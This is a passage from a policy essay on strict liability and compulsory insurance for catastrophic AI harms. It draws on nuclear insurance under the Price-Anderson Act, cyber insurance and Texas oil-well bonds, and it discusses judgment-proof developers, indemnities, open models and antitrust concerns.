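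| Basic | 10 | 2,000 | 2,010 | 160 | 170 |
| Advanced | 50 | 1,000 | 1,050 | 80 | 130 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 200 | 400 | 16 | 216 |

With $200 billion of cover, the company does best under the comprehensive regime. Its managers may find it easy to ignore a disaster that will probably never happen, but they can't ignore a premium that would be $1.8 billion higher this year under the basic regime. The premium also affects whether the company releases the model. Without insurance, it would release it for $100 million in earnings, but with full cover it would need to earn more than $400 million, the cost to society of the safest release.

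With $16 billion of cover, the company stops at the advanced regime, because moving to the comprehensive one would cost another $150 million and save only $64 million in premiums. The move would save more than it cost only if the cover exceeded $37.5 billion.

No insurer sells that much coverage. Trout treats $20 billion, well below that amount, as the most commercial insurers could cover for one company. He puts the combined surplus of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, so a single $200 billion claim would use up nearly a fifth of it.

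### Keeping an insured company careful

The premiums in the table fall only because the insurer can see the company's precautions. If it can't, and charges every developer $1 billion for full cover, the company can save $10 million by dropping even the basic regime, because the insurer will pay for a disaster either way. Dropping it doubles the chance of disaster from 1% to 2%. Because of this moral hazard, badly priced insurance can be worse than none.

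One remedy is a deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays itself. In this example, a deductible of more than $1 billion would bring the company back to the basic regime. No deductible could move it to the advanced regime, because it would need more than $8 billion at stake to prefer that and has only $5 billion. Deductibles can restore the incentives a company had before it was insured, but they can't make a company with few assets more careful than it was then.

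An insurer that covers an AI developer has to know what the developer is doing. It can audit the developer's safeguards and charge less for better ones, or refuse to sell a policy until the developer adopts them. Refusal is a weak threat unless insurance is compulsory, in which case a developer that no insurer will accept can't legally operate.

Insurers can also refuse to pay a claim if the policyholder broke the policy's terms. This gives the company a strong reason to comply, but it could leave the families of the hospital patients with nothing if the company had no money of its own. A compulsory scheme could make the insurer pay the families first and then recover what it can from the company.

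Some of the best evidence that insurers can reduce accidents comes from gas stations. American owners of underground fuel tanks must show that they can pay to clean up a leak, and many states set up public funds to cover the cost. In the mid-1990s Michigan's fund closed, so owners there had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for tanks that were likely to leak. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found in a 2011 study, cited by Trout, that this change made costly leaks more than 20% less frequent. They estimated that it prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and avoided more than $400 million in cleanup costs and environmental harm, because owners closed or replaced bad tanks before they leaked.

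The study compares private insurers with a public fund, though, not with owners who had no insurance and faced the whole bill themselves. It shows that risk-based premiums work better than a fund that ignores risk. Fuel tanks are also easy to insure because there are thousands of them, they leak often enough to produce good statistics, and an inspector can determine a tank's age and material.

Other research on pollution is less encouraging. Trout reports that some studies found little benefit from insurance against frequent, minor pollution and others found that it made pollution worse, while insurance against oil spills and leaking tanks has tended to reduce harm. He thinks insurers work harder when one loss could be very large. People in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

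### How the United States insures nuclear accidents

In the early years of the nuclear industry, American electricity companies largely refused to build plants because they couldn't find affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. It has extended the Act several times, most recently until the end of 2065.

The Price-Anderson Act makes a reactor's owner responsible for all damages courts award to the public, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. After a severe release of radiation, which the Act calls an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the owner must also give up most of its legal defenses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The owner could no longer avoid liability by showing that it had run the reactor carefully, so the rule comes close to strict liability.

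The owner of each site must buy $500 million of private insurance. A single pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers, sells all of it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium in 2025 at about $1.5 million per site, or 0.3% of the amount insured.

If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. This charge is called a retrospective premium because the owners pay it only after an accident. If an accident caused $10 billion of damage, the site's insurance would pay $500 million and the owners would owe the other $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor. Owners owe at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the money would take a little over four years.

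Together, the insurance and the charges come to about $15.5 billion for one accident. A 5% surcharge can raise the total to $16.3 billion, and the industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress would have to decide whether to help the remaining victims, and the Act doesn't specify a funding source.

These sums have grown. Owners had to buy only $450 million of private insurance per site until the start of 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. The regulator adjusts the retrospective premium for inflation every five years and raised it by almost 25% in the 2023 adjustment, according to Morgan Lewis' *Large Increases to Price-Anderson Act Secondary-Layer Protection in Inflation Adjustments* (2023).

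### What the nuclear scheme has achieved

The largest test so far came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The private insurers had $140 million available. When the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area, insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses. The insurers also replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families and later settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the total paid in claims and legal costs at about $71 million.

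This is good evidence that insurers can help victims quickly when it is clear in advance who will pay. We can learn little from it about a disaster, because no American accident has exhausted the private insurance and no owner has had to pay the retrospective premium. The waiver of legal defenses didn't apply at Three Mile Island either, because the regulator decided the release was not severe enough to count as an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. A similar definition in an AI law could exclude accidents that most people would call serious.

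The retrospective premium does little to make an owner more careful with its own reactor, because a company with one reactor would pay at most $158 million, plus any surcharge, whether the accident happened at its own reactor or someone else's. But the premium gives every owner a reason to care about the others' safety. Friedman hopes that shared liability would make AI developers watch one another, and the nuclear industry has built institutions for doing so. Its mutual insurer, a company owned by its policyholders, covers damage to the plants themselves and requires members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants. Trout (2024) reports in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that after one utility ignored warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the regulator, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs.

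American Nuclear Insurers also employs engineers to inspect and rate each plant, and a poor rating raises the plant's premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the regulator's findings. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. A 1975 government study had estimated once in every 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

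That is an impressive result for insurers who had very little data, but they may have been partly lucky. Insurers usually charge extra when they are uncertain, and a study that infers risk from premiums could mistake that extra charge for a forecast. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) gives insurers some of the credit for a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents at nuclear plants. Their contribution is hard to separate from the effects of a federal regulator that can shut plants down and of owners' interest in protecting a very valuable asset.

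### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act say its cap on liability lets the nuclear industry escape the full cost of its worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and has cost the public more than $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Service calculates that liability for a similar accident in the United States would be capped at $47.8 billion, because the owners would pay separately for each of the three reactors. Supporters answer that the Act guarantees victims a source of money that ordinary lawsuits might not, at little cost to taxpayers.

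The public bears the risk above the cap, as the critics say, but it also bears much of that risk without a cap, since a bankrupt company can't pay. In Ramakrishnan's example, the uninsured company bears only $50 million of the $2 billion in expected harm. If the law capped the company's liability at $16 billion and made it insure that amount, the company would choose the advanced regime. The expected harm would fall to $1 billion, and the premium would cover $80 million of it. Other people would still bear $920 million, less than half of the $1.95 billion they bear when the company is uninsured.

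The same $16 billion cap would increase expected harm if the company were rich. Under strict liability without a cap, a developer with $200 billion to lose would choose the comprehensive regime, and the expected harm would be $200 million. With the cap, it would choose the advanced regime instead, and the expected harm would rise to $1 billion. A limit that suited a small utility in 1957 could therefore be a large subsidy to Alphabet.

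### Trout's proposals for AI

Trout first proposed a nuclear-style scheme for AI in the 2024 paper, when he was an independent researcher. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law could define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the kind of threat or what was harmed. The developer would lose most of its legal defenses, though it could still argue that the claimant had caused the harm or failed to limit it.

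Liability would also be exclusive. If a hospital supplier used a developer's model and the model caused a catastrophe, the victims could sue only the developer. Trout thinks this would reduce litigation. Insurers could also offer the developer more coverage, because they wouldn't have to keep money in reserve for claims against the supplier over the same event.

He would cap the developer's liability well above what the developer could be expected to pay from its own assets, so that the cap wouldn't protect it more than bankruptcy already does. He expects premiums to be unaffordable without a cap. He also doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers take more care. He expects it would mainly lead them to reduce their activity, which could deprive the public of benefits that developers can't charge for.

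Like Weil, Trout wants insurers to restrain overconfident developers. He adds that the developer that most underestimates the danger is likely to move fastest and win the market. Economists call this the winner's curse. An insurer with a more realistic view of the danger would charge that developer for the risk up front.

His 2025 article is more specific about the insurance. By then he was working for an AI insurance company, though he says he finished the research before joining and that the company didn't fund it. His conclusion doesn't obviously favor his employer, since he warns against requiring many businesses to buy small policies. He expects that if the law required about $100 million of cover for all sorts of AI accidents, insurers would compete by charging too little and would wait for claims before studying the risk.

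He would instead require only the few frontier developers to insure, and only against specified catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a high financial strength rating. The policy couldn't exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from biological and other weapons. A developer also couldn't use a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Google and Microsoft already have captives. A premium Google pays to its own subsidiary stays within the group, and the subsidiary is unlikely to order its parent to delay a model.

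Trout hopes developers will set up a mutual insurer. It would return any surplus to its members, which would lower premiums. Members could also lend it the engineers that ordinary insurers lack. If developers refused, the government could force insurance companies to form a pool like the one for nuclear plants. A single insurer could fund safety research without helping a competitor.

Weil's point that negligence law can discourage new safeguards also applies to a single insurer covering every frontier developer. A better safeguard might make all its customers look careless, so the insurer could save money by keeping the industry's standards low. Under strict liability, it would gain from research into better safeguards. Trout thinks this effect would be weaker in practice than in theory.

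The weakest part of the plan is the amount of cover. If the company in Ramakrishnan's example bought a $2 billion policy, it and its insurer would together have $7 billion at stake, less than the $8 billion needed to make the advanced regime worthwhile. The premium therefore wouldn't change the company's choice. The insurer could refuse to sell a policy unless the company adopted the comprehensive regime, but this would save the insurer only $18 million in expected claims and cost the company another $190 million. An insurer that cared only about its average costs wouldn't impose that condition.

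Trout would answer that insurers care about more than average losses. A $2 billion claim could ruin a specialized insurer, and its regulators would step in well before it failed. The insurer might therefore demand expensive precautions that its expected claims don't justify. He accepts that, for the largest developers, insurance would add little to the money already available. But it would give an outsider a financial reason to inspect them, and $2 billion may be enough for that.

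A mutual would also need money before it could pay a claim. If five developers each paid a premium of $200 million a year, it would take two years to collect enough for one $2 billion payment. Members could promise to pay more after an accident, as nuclear owners do, but an AI disaster might damage all their businesses at once.

### Would anyone sell the insurance?

Insurers are moving away from covering AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from corporate policies by April 2026. CSIS says that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. The large insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked for permission in 2025, although AIG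 said it had no immediate plans to use it.

Many American insurers build their policies from standard forms drafted by Verisk. In January 2026 Verisk introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The broadest exclusion removes a business's general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation when they arise out of generative AI. A narrower one removes only the cover for defamation and similar harms. A hospital with the broad exclusion would have no general liability cover if its chatbot gave a visitor dangerous advice.

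Most current policies predate these forms and probably still cover ordinary AI accidents, but they are less likely to cover catastrophes. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. If a criminal used a model to shut down forty hospitals, the developer's insurer might therefore refuse to pay even under an old policy.

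Frontier developers have little insurance for their size. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, less than a quarter of the $1.3 billion that a jury might award the families of 130 hospital patients. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit and is using its own funds. A few specialist insurers sell policies written for AI, but they cover each customer for at most $25 million to $50 million.

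Insurers have good reasons to hesitate to cover AI. They can't see how a customer uses AI or whether its safeguards work, and they have few past losses to learn from. They also fear that one failure could produce thousands of claims at once, because many businesses rely on the same few models. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism or charged far more for it. Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much as before for each dollar of cover.

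Trout asked insurers what they would charge for the cover he has in mind. He concluded that a few might sell a developer up to a few hundred million dollars of it, at a yearly price of 6–10% of the amount insured, compared with about 0.3% for a nuclear site. He expects nobody to sell much more than $500 million of cover unless the government intervenes, so a law that simply ordered developers to buy $2 billion of it could amount to a ban on frontier AI. If insurers did sell such a policy at 10%, it would cost $200 million a year. OpenAI or Anthropic could easily pay that, but a small rival might not be able to.

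The nuclear industry had the same problem, and Congress solved it with a pool of insurers and a cap on liability. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar government backstop for AI losses that private insurers can't absorb, starting with a national database of AI incidents that insurers could use to set prices. CSIS mainly worries that businesses without insurance will stop adopting AI, while Trout mainly worries that developers without insurers will be careless. A backstop that charged developers too little would support adoption but make developers more careless.

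### What cyber insurance failed to do

The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff think the nuclear comparison is too hopeful. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), they look instead at insurance against hacking and data breaches. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security convened experts to discuss expanding that market, believing that insurers would identify the best defenses and reward companies for using them. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that it did little to make computers more secure.

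Insurers found it hard to tell whether a customer was well protected. They relied on long questionnaires, but a company could truthfully say that it required a second form of identification besides a password and still have overlooked some old accounts. Thorough inspections cost money, and an insurer that insisted on them could lose customers to one that didn't. Most insurers ended up basing premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid about the same as before, as with the flat premium in the earlier example.

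Cyber insurers also had poor data, because companies hid attacks when they could and hackers changed their methods. Claims for ransomware, in which hackers lock a company's files and demand payment, rose so sharply in 2019 and 2020 that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) add in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers sometimes made it harder to learn from an attack. The lawyers they supplied didn't always want a record of which safeguards had been in place, because a plaintiff might use it in court.

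Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be worse, since AI systems are harder to inspect and nobody agrees on which safeguards work. They think insurers will help developers avoid liability rather than prevent accidents. They would prefer that regulators require companies to report incidents and run audits and tests. Their position is close to Ramakrishnan's, though they are more doubtful than he is that liability can make AI safer.

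Trout accepts much of this history but thinks it stops too early. Cyber insurers have recently begun to scan customers' systems continuously, and they now agree on some safeguards that every customer must have. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* likewise credits nervous insurers with making it standard to require a second form of identification. Trout adds that AI models are fairly cheap to test, because an insurer can pay experts to attack a running model, which nobody can do with a nuclear reactor.

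He also argues that a crude premium is better than none. If an insurer charged developers according to how widely they released their models, the premium wouldn't reward better safeguards, but it would make a wide release more expensive. It would therefore reduce the activity level without changing the care level. This is a fair point, but such a premium lacks most of what makes insurance attractive, and a tax on computing power would have the same effect without an insurer.

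The cyber market is better evidence about voluntary insurance than about Trout's plan. Cyber insurers competed for thousands of customers and mostly excluded catastrophes, whereas Trout's insurer would have to cover catastrophes for a handful of customers who couldn't go elsewhere. Schwarcz himself, in earlier work with Kenneth Abraham, accepted that specialized insurers can be good at reducing losses. But expertise would still be scarce, and a mutual that borrowed engineers from OpenAI and Anthropic would be asking them to judge their employers' models or those of rivals.

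Strict liability would give both insurers and developers less reason to hide evidence of carelessness. Trout compares it with the American laws of the 1910s that made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Factories changed in many other ways over that period, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to insurers.

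### Paying twice for the same injury

In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), Mark Geistfeld, a law professor who leads the American Law Institute's work on AI liability, objects to the cost of insurance under strict liability. Most people who get hurt already have some insurance. If a chatbot's bad advice puts a user in the hospital, her health insurer pays the bill. If the developer is strictly liable, he argues, it will buy insurance against the same bill and raise its prices to cover the premium, so the user will pay for two policies that cover the same injury.

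He accepts that strict liability might make AI safer, given how hard it is to prove carelessness, but argues that the added safety may not be worth what people pay for it. Suppose strict liability would prevent $10 a year in injuries to each user of a chatbot, but the extra insurance would add $15 to the yearly price. Each user would be $5 a year worse off.

Health insurers can sometimes recover their costs from the company that caused an injury. This should make health insurance cheaper, though part of the recovered money goes to lawyers. How much duplication remains is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a broken arm and an epidemic.

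The objection is strongest against strict liability for everyday injuries, which health insurance usually covers, and weaker for catastrophes. The hospital patients in the imagined attack may never have used the model, so they wouldn't pay its higher price. Health insurance also wouldn't replace the income a dead patient's family had depended on, and many families have little or no life insurance. Strict liability limited to catastrophes would duplicate far less of people's existing cover.

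## Whether liability favours large developers

Many critics of liability predict that it will protect the richest developers from competition, because only they will be able to afford lawyers and insurance. But liability may instead favour smaller developers because of the judgment-proof problem, which is that a company with few assets has little to lose in court.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has a stake in the argument because it invests in startups. In *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime*, it warns that audits, impact assessments and compelled disclosures take time and money that startups lack and richer rivals can spare. But these are costs of regulating how companies develop AI, and in the guide a16z often prefers to apply existing liability law to harmful uses instead. According to Weil, Kevin Frazier does make the argument about liability, fearing that ambiguous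 and inconsistent state rules would put smaller developers at a disadvantage.

Lawsuits can cost a small defendant as much as a large one. Suppose defending a suit costs $5 million, even if the developer wins. Ten suits would use up 5% of the assets of a company with $1 billion, but only 0.05% of those of a company with $100 billion. The richer company can also afford to settle or to wait years for a verdict. A settlement as large as Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement would bankrupt the smaller company. Strict liability might make each suit cheaper, since the parties wouldn't have to argue about whether the developer was careful, but it would probably also lead to more suits.

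### Two developers with the same risk

Strict liability favours smaller developers when the potential harm exceeds what they can pay. Suppose two developers, one with $100 billion in assets and the other with $1 billion, each release a model with a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in harm. Each imposes $500 million of expected harm on other people. Under strict liability, the larger developer can pay for the whole disaster, so its expected loss is also $500 million. The smaller developer can't lose more than its $1 billion, so its expected loss is only $10 million.

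The table gives each company's expected cost for harms of different sizes, leaving out legal fees.

| Harm, with a 1% chance | Company with $1 billion | Company with $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| $50 billion | $10 million | $500 million |
| $50 billion, with compulsory full insurance at a fair price | $500 million | $500 million |

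The two predictions therefore apply to different accidents. When both companies can pay for the harm, they expect to owe the same damages, and legal fees burden the smaller one more. When the harm exceeds $1 billion, the smaller company gains an advantage that grows with the harm.

That advantage can determine which company stays in the market. If each model would earn $300 million, the larger developer would expect to lose $200 million by releasing its model and would not release it. The smaller one would expect to make $290 million and would release a model that is just as dangerous. If both had to buy full insurance, neither would release a model at those earnings, but if each model would earn $800 million, both could pay the premium and keep $300 million.

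A fair premium therefore removes the smaller company's advantage, but insurers usually charge more than the loss they expect. If they charged double, the $1 billion premium would take everything the smaller company has. If the law let the larger company cover its own risk, its expected cost would still be $500 million. The smaller company would then have a $500 million disadvantage instead of a $490 million advantage. Trout's ban on pure captives would reduce this disadvantage, because large developers would also have to buy insurance from outsiders.

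### Texas oil and gas producers

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studies a 2001 Texas law that had a similar effect on the oil and gas industry. Producers are supposed to plug old wells with cement so that they don't contaminate groundwater, but some small companies closed down instead and left the state to plug their wells. The law required every producer to have a bond. Most bought one from an insurer, which promised to pay the state up to a set amount if the company closed without cleaning up.

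According to Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), Texas had required bonds from some producers since 1991, but those with good records could pay $100 a year instead, and most did. Under the new law, a company with up to ten wells could cover them all with a $25,000 bond. Insurers typically charged 1–2.5% of a bond's value, so a safe company would pay at most $625 a year. A company with weak finances or a poor safety record could pay 10–15% or more, or at least $2,500.

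Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual license, and the renewal month depended on when it had first registered. So for a year, some producers needed bonds and others didn't yet, for reasons unrelated to their size or safety. This let Boomhower separate the effect of the law from changes in the oil price and other events that affected all producers.

Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* shows that the requirement raised the share of firms leaving the industry by 5–7 percentage points, from a base of about 10% a year. Nearly all the additional firms that left were small. Among firms that had been producing since before 1997, 28% of the smallest fifth left during the year of the rollout, up from 16.5% the year before. The rate for the largest fifth stayed at about 7%. According to the 2015 study, the firms that left had committed 42% more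 violations per well than those that stayed.

Most of the oil and gas stayed in production. Small firms that remained cut their output by about 5%, and many sold drilling rights. In a normal year, the smallest 60% of firms transferred about 4% of their best sites, but during the rollout they transferred almost 13%. Boomhower found that most production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some expensive production ended, but it may have done more harm than good.

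Environmental outcomes improved a great deal. Firms leaving the industry had been abandoning about 16 wells a month, and afterwards they abandoned about three. Measured per site, the decline was 65%. Violations of water protection rules fell by 25%, and blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69%. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) points out that the drop in violations was concentrated among small drillers. Boomhower's earlier estimates suggest that most of the drop came from firms that stayed in business and became more careful, rather than from the worst firms leaving.

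The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on departures, because Boomhower had to compare several years before the law with several years after it, and something else could have changed in the meantime. When he used neighboring Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall in blowouts was 51% instead of 69%, which is still large.

The bonds also left some large risks uncovered. When Weatherly Oil and Gas went bankrupt in 2019, it abandoned several hundred Texas wells, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. Under the 2001 rules, a $250,000 bond could cover any number of wells above 100. At the state's estimate of $2 per foot, plugging 300 wells of average depth would cost about $2 million, eight times the value of the bond.

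### Should the law exclude companies that can't cover their risks?

Texans disagreed about whether the law should push small producers out. An opinion piece in a Midland newspaper warned that the law could close thousands of honest family businesses. The San Antonio Express-News took the other side under the headline "Can't Afford the Bond? Then Don't Run a Well." The law caused roughly 300 extra firms to leave an industry of about 5,300.

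The newspaper's argument is right when a project is worth less than the harm it risks. A developer that earns $300 million from a model while imposing $500 million of expected harm is profitable only because other people bear most of that harm, and the insurance requirement is meant to drive such a developer out of the market.

But an insurance requirement can also exclude a company that ought to operate. A startup whose model would earn $800 million could afford a fair premium of $500 million, but insurers might not sell it a policy, or investors might not lend it the money in time. Its customers would then lose a useful product because the insurance market had failed, even though the model was worth its risk.

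Losing a few companies would also harm competition more in AI than in oil and gas. Texas still had thousands of oil and gas producers after the law took effect, and larger firms could run the wells they took over. There are only a few frontier developers, so if two closed, the others could raise prices. A larger rival might buy their models and hire their engineers, which would preserve the technology, but the market would still have fewer competitors.

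Small drillers make up about 80% of Wyoming's registered operators, and the state has tried to keep them in business while still requiring bonds. Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Fights Biden Rule Some Say Tries To Price Out Oil* (2025) reported that under a new law, the state can provide bonds to struggling companies based on their expected earnings and recover the money through a levy over the life of the well. The state has $45 million to start the scheme. A government could similarly lend AI startups the money for their insurance premiums. If it also paid part of the premiums, it would restore the advantage that the insurance requirement was supposed to remove.

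Some people who worry about AI catastrophes still oppose strict liability because they doubt it would make companies leave such a lucrative business. They also expect governments competing with China to reject any rule that might slow their own developers. The Texas results are consistent with the first point, since the smallest fifth of producers earned less than $27,000 a year and had little reason to stay. If the critics are right, the richest AI developers would pay for their accidents and carry on, and any companies that left would be those earning the least.

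### Exempting small companies

Legislatures often try to protect small companies by setting a threshold. The Future of Life Institute's bill bases its threshold on computing power, and Illinois's SB 3444 would also have counted spending on computing. California's frontier AI law imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Such exemptions make more sense for paperwork than for damages. A startup has to pay for a compulsory audit even if its model never hurts anyone, but it owes no damages unless the model causes harm. An exemption from strict liability therefore most helps the startups whose models are dangerous.

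A revenue threshold can make the judgment-proof problem worse. In the two-developer example, it might exempt the smaller company, which has $1 billion, and leave the larger one strictly liable. The smaller company already ignores 98% of the expected harm. With the exemption, it could ignore the rest too, unless a court found it careless.

Computing power is a better guide to danger, but researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Two equally dangerous models could therefore fall under different rules. A threshold based on what a model can do would treat them alike, but it would require testing both.

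### Passing the risk to smaller companies

Large companies can also pass a risk to someone who can't pay for it. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) examines hundreds of thousands of oil and gas wells that changed hands between 1992 and 2023. Low-earning wells were especially likely to go to companies worth little. The new owners produced about as much from them but were less likely to plug them. The sellers included large, profitable companies, according to a summary by the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy.

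An AI developer can pass on risk by making its business customers sign an indemnity, a promise to reimburse it if someone sues. The Future of Life Institute says frontier developers use such contracts to push responsibility onto startups that have little ability to test or fix the underlying model. Its bill would void any contract that forces another party to indemnify a frontier developer, and would exempt deployers, universities and ordinary users from its strict liability rule.

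Suppose a startup with $20 million uses a frontier model to run an appointment system for hospitals. A fault in the model shuts the hospitals down, and a court orders the developer to pay $1.3 billion. If the startup had agreed to indemnify the developer, the developer could take its $20 million, which would bankrupt the startup but cover less than 2% of the damages. For a $5 million claim, the startup could reimburse the developer in full, leaving the developer little financial reason to fix the fault. The bill mainly addresses catastrophes, but a ban on indemnities would probably help small companies most in ordinary lawsuits.

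Under the ban, deployers would still pay for the risk, because developers would expect to pay more damages and would raise their prices to cover them. But many customers would share that cost, instead of one startup going bankrupt after an accident.

A complete ban on indemnities goes too far if the deployer caused the harm. For example, a company might switch off a model's safeguards and give the model control of a hospital's computers. Victims could still sue that company for negligence, because the bill leaves existing claims in place. But if they collected from the developer instead, the developer would want some of the money back from the company. A narrower law could void indemnities for faults in the model and allow them for harm that the deployer caused through carelessness.

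Indemnities can also help large developers win customers. Some large developers already promise to defend business customers against certain copyright claims. A hospital has good reason to value such a promise from a company with $100 billion, but little reason to value one from a startup that would go bankrupt before paying.

### Developers who give their models away

The institute's bill would also cover open models, which anyone can download. A frontier developer that publishes a model's parameters would be strictly liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that the model causes, including those caused by versions that other people have modified. The institute had already asked the European Union to include both commercial and non-commercial open models in its liability rules, in *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*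 (Fernandez, 2023).

A developer that gives its model away can't charge users for the risk, monitor what they do or take back their copies. It may still benefit from, for example, a better reputation among engineers it wants to hire. Suppose releasing the model is worth $20 million to the developer and $500 million to the public, but carries a 0.1% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe over five years. The expected harm is then $100 million.

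Releasing the model is good for society. A developer with $200 billion would expect to lose $80 million by releasing it, so it would keep the model private. A developer with $1 billion would expect to pay only $1 million in damages, so it would release the model. If the chance of catastrophe were 1% instead, the expected harm would be $1 billion and nobody should release it. The richer developer would still keep the model private, but the smaller one would release it, because it would expect to pay only $10 million. In this example, strict liability deters only the richer developer, whether or not the release is good for society.

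Compulsory insurance would prevent the smaller company's dangerous release, but it would also prevent the worthwhile one, since neither developer would pay a $100 million premium to gain $20 million. The government could subsidize worthwhile releases, but it would have to identify them before anyone had used the model.

Startups would also lose out if the richest developers stopped publishing their models, because a company that builds on a free model doesn't depend on a frontier developer's prices or contract terms. The five-year limit would reduce the cost of publishing, and it is somewhat reasonable, because better models will usually have replaced an old one by then. But people would still have copies of the old model, and anyone harmed by their use of it after the limit would have no strict liability claim against its developer.

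### When cooperation becomes a cartel

Some remedies for the judgment-proof problem could also reduce competition. Under Trout's plan, the frontier developers could jointly own a single mutual insurer. Friedman's rule would make them pay for one another's disasters, which would give them a reason to monitor one another.

The argument for such cooperation is that competition can make every developer less careful. Friedman compares the industry to a prisoner's dilemma, in which every developer might prefer to slow down but none wants to do it alone. Like Weil, he worries that companies will spend too little on safety work that rivals can copy. Trout cites research showing that companies facing more competition may spend less on safety research, because each has fewer sales from which to recover the cost. He points out that American car insurers have jointly funded an institute that develops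 safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes.

The antitrust objection is that rivals who meet to discuss safety can also agree not to compete. If five developers agree to delay their next models for six months, they might prevent an accident, but they also save money on research and keep selling their old models at high prices. Cooperation can even slow safety work. In 1969, the US Justice Department sued the large American carmakers, alleging that their joint program on pollution controls had become an agreement not to compete in developing them. The companies settled without admitting the allegation.

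Friedman thinks genuine cooperation on safety would probably survive the "rule of reason", under which a court weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. To remove any doubt, he suggests adding an antitrust exemption to the law. Developers would probably need one for an agreement to delay models. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding among engineers, who had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the rule of reason doesn't allow the defense that competition itself is dangerous. An agreement to share testing methods would be much easier to defend.

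A mutual insurer would have even more power if the law required every developer to buy insurance and no one else sold it. Its members could then decide who was allowed to compete with them. Suppose a newcomer applies for cover that should cost $500 million, and the mutual asks for $1 billion. The members might believe the newcomer is reckless, or they might want to keep it out of the market. Outsiders would have trouble telling which, because nobody knows the right price for the risk.

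Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, prefers compulsory insurance to private certification because insurers lose their own money when they misjudge a risk. A mutual's money comes from the developers it insures, so its judgments are less independent. Several competing insurers would be less able than a mutual to shut out a newcomer, but Trout fears that they would compete by charging and checking too little.

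Friedman's rule could discourage newcomers too. In the earlier example, one company's disaster left its rivals owing $195 billion. A newcomer responsible for only 2% of that would owe $3.9 billion, so if it had $1 billion, another company's mistake would bankrupt it.

A legislature could reduce these dangers while still letting developers cooperate. It could require the mutual to accept any developer that meets published safety conditions, and to let a regulator review its prices and refusals. Independent staff could inspect each company's models without showing them to its rivals. An antitrust exemption could cover shared research and safety tests but not agreements on prices. Agreements to delay a model are harder to classify, because the same delay can prevent a disaster and protect the members' profits. A regulator might have to approve each one.

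Cooperation was easier for the nuclear industry because most American electricity companies used to have a local monopoly, so a company that showed its safety problems to another rarely risked losing customers to it. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and researchers, so an inspector from a rival company could learn a lot that has nothing to do with safety.

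## Whether lawsuits restrain powerful companies

Supporters of strict liability want it to restrain powerful companies as well as prevent accidents. A lawsuit can restrain a company by making it pay its victims, exposing how it behaved, or limiting what its managers can decide in future. It can do one of these without the others. If the developer in the hospital case paid the families $1.3 billion in a confidential settlement, the public would learn little and the same managers would decide how to release the next model.

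### What a trial reveals

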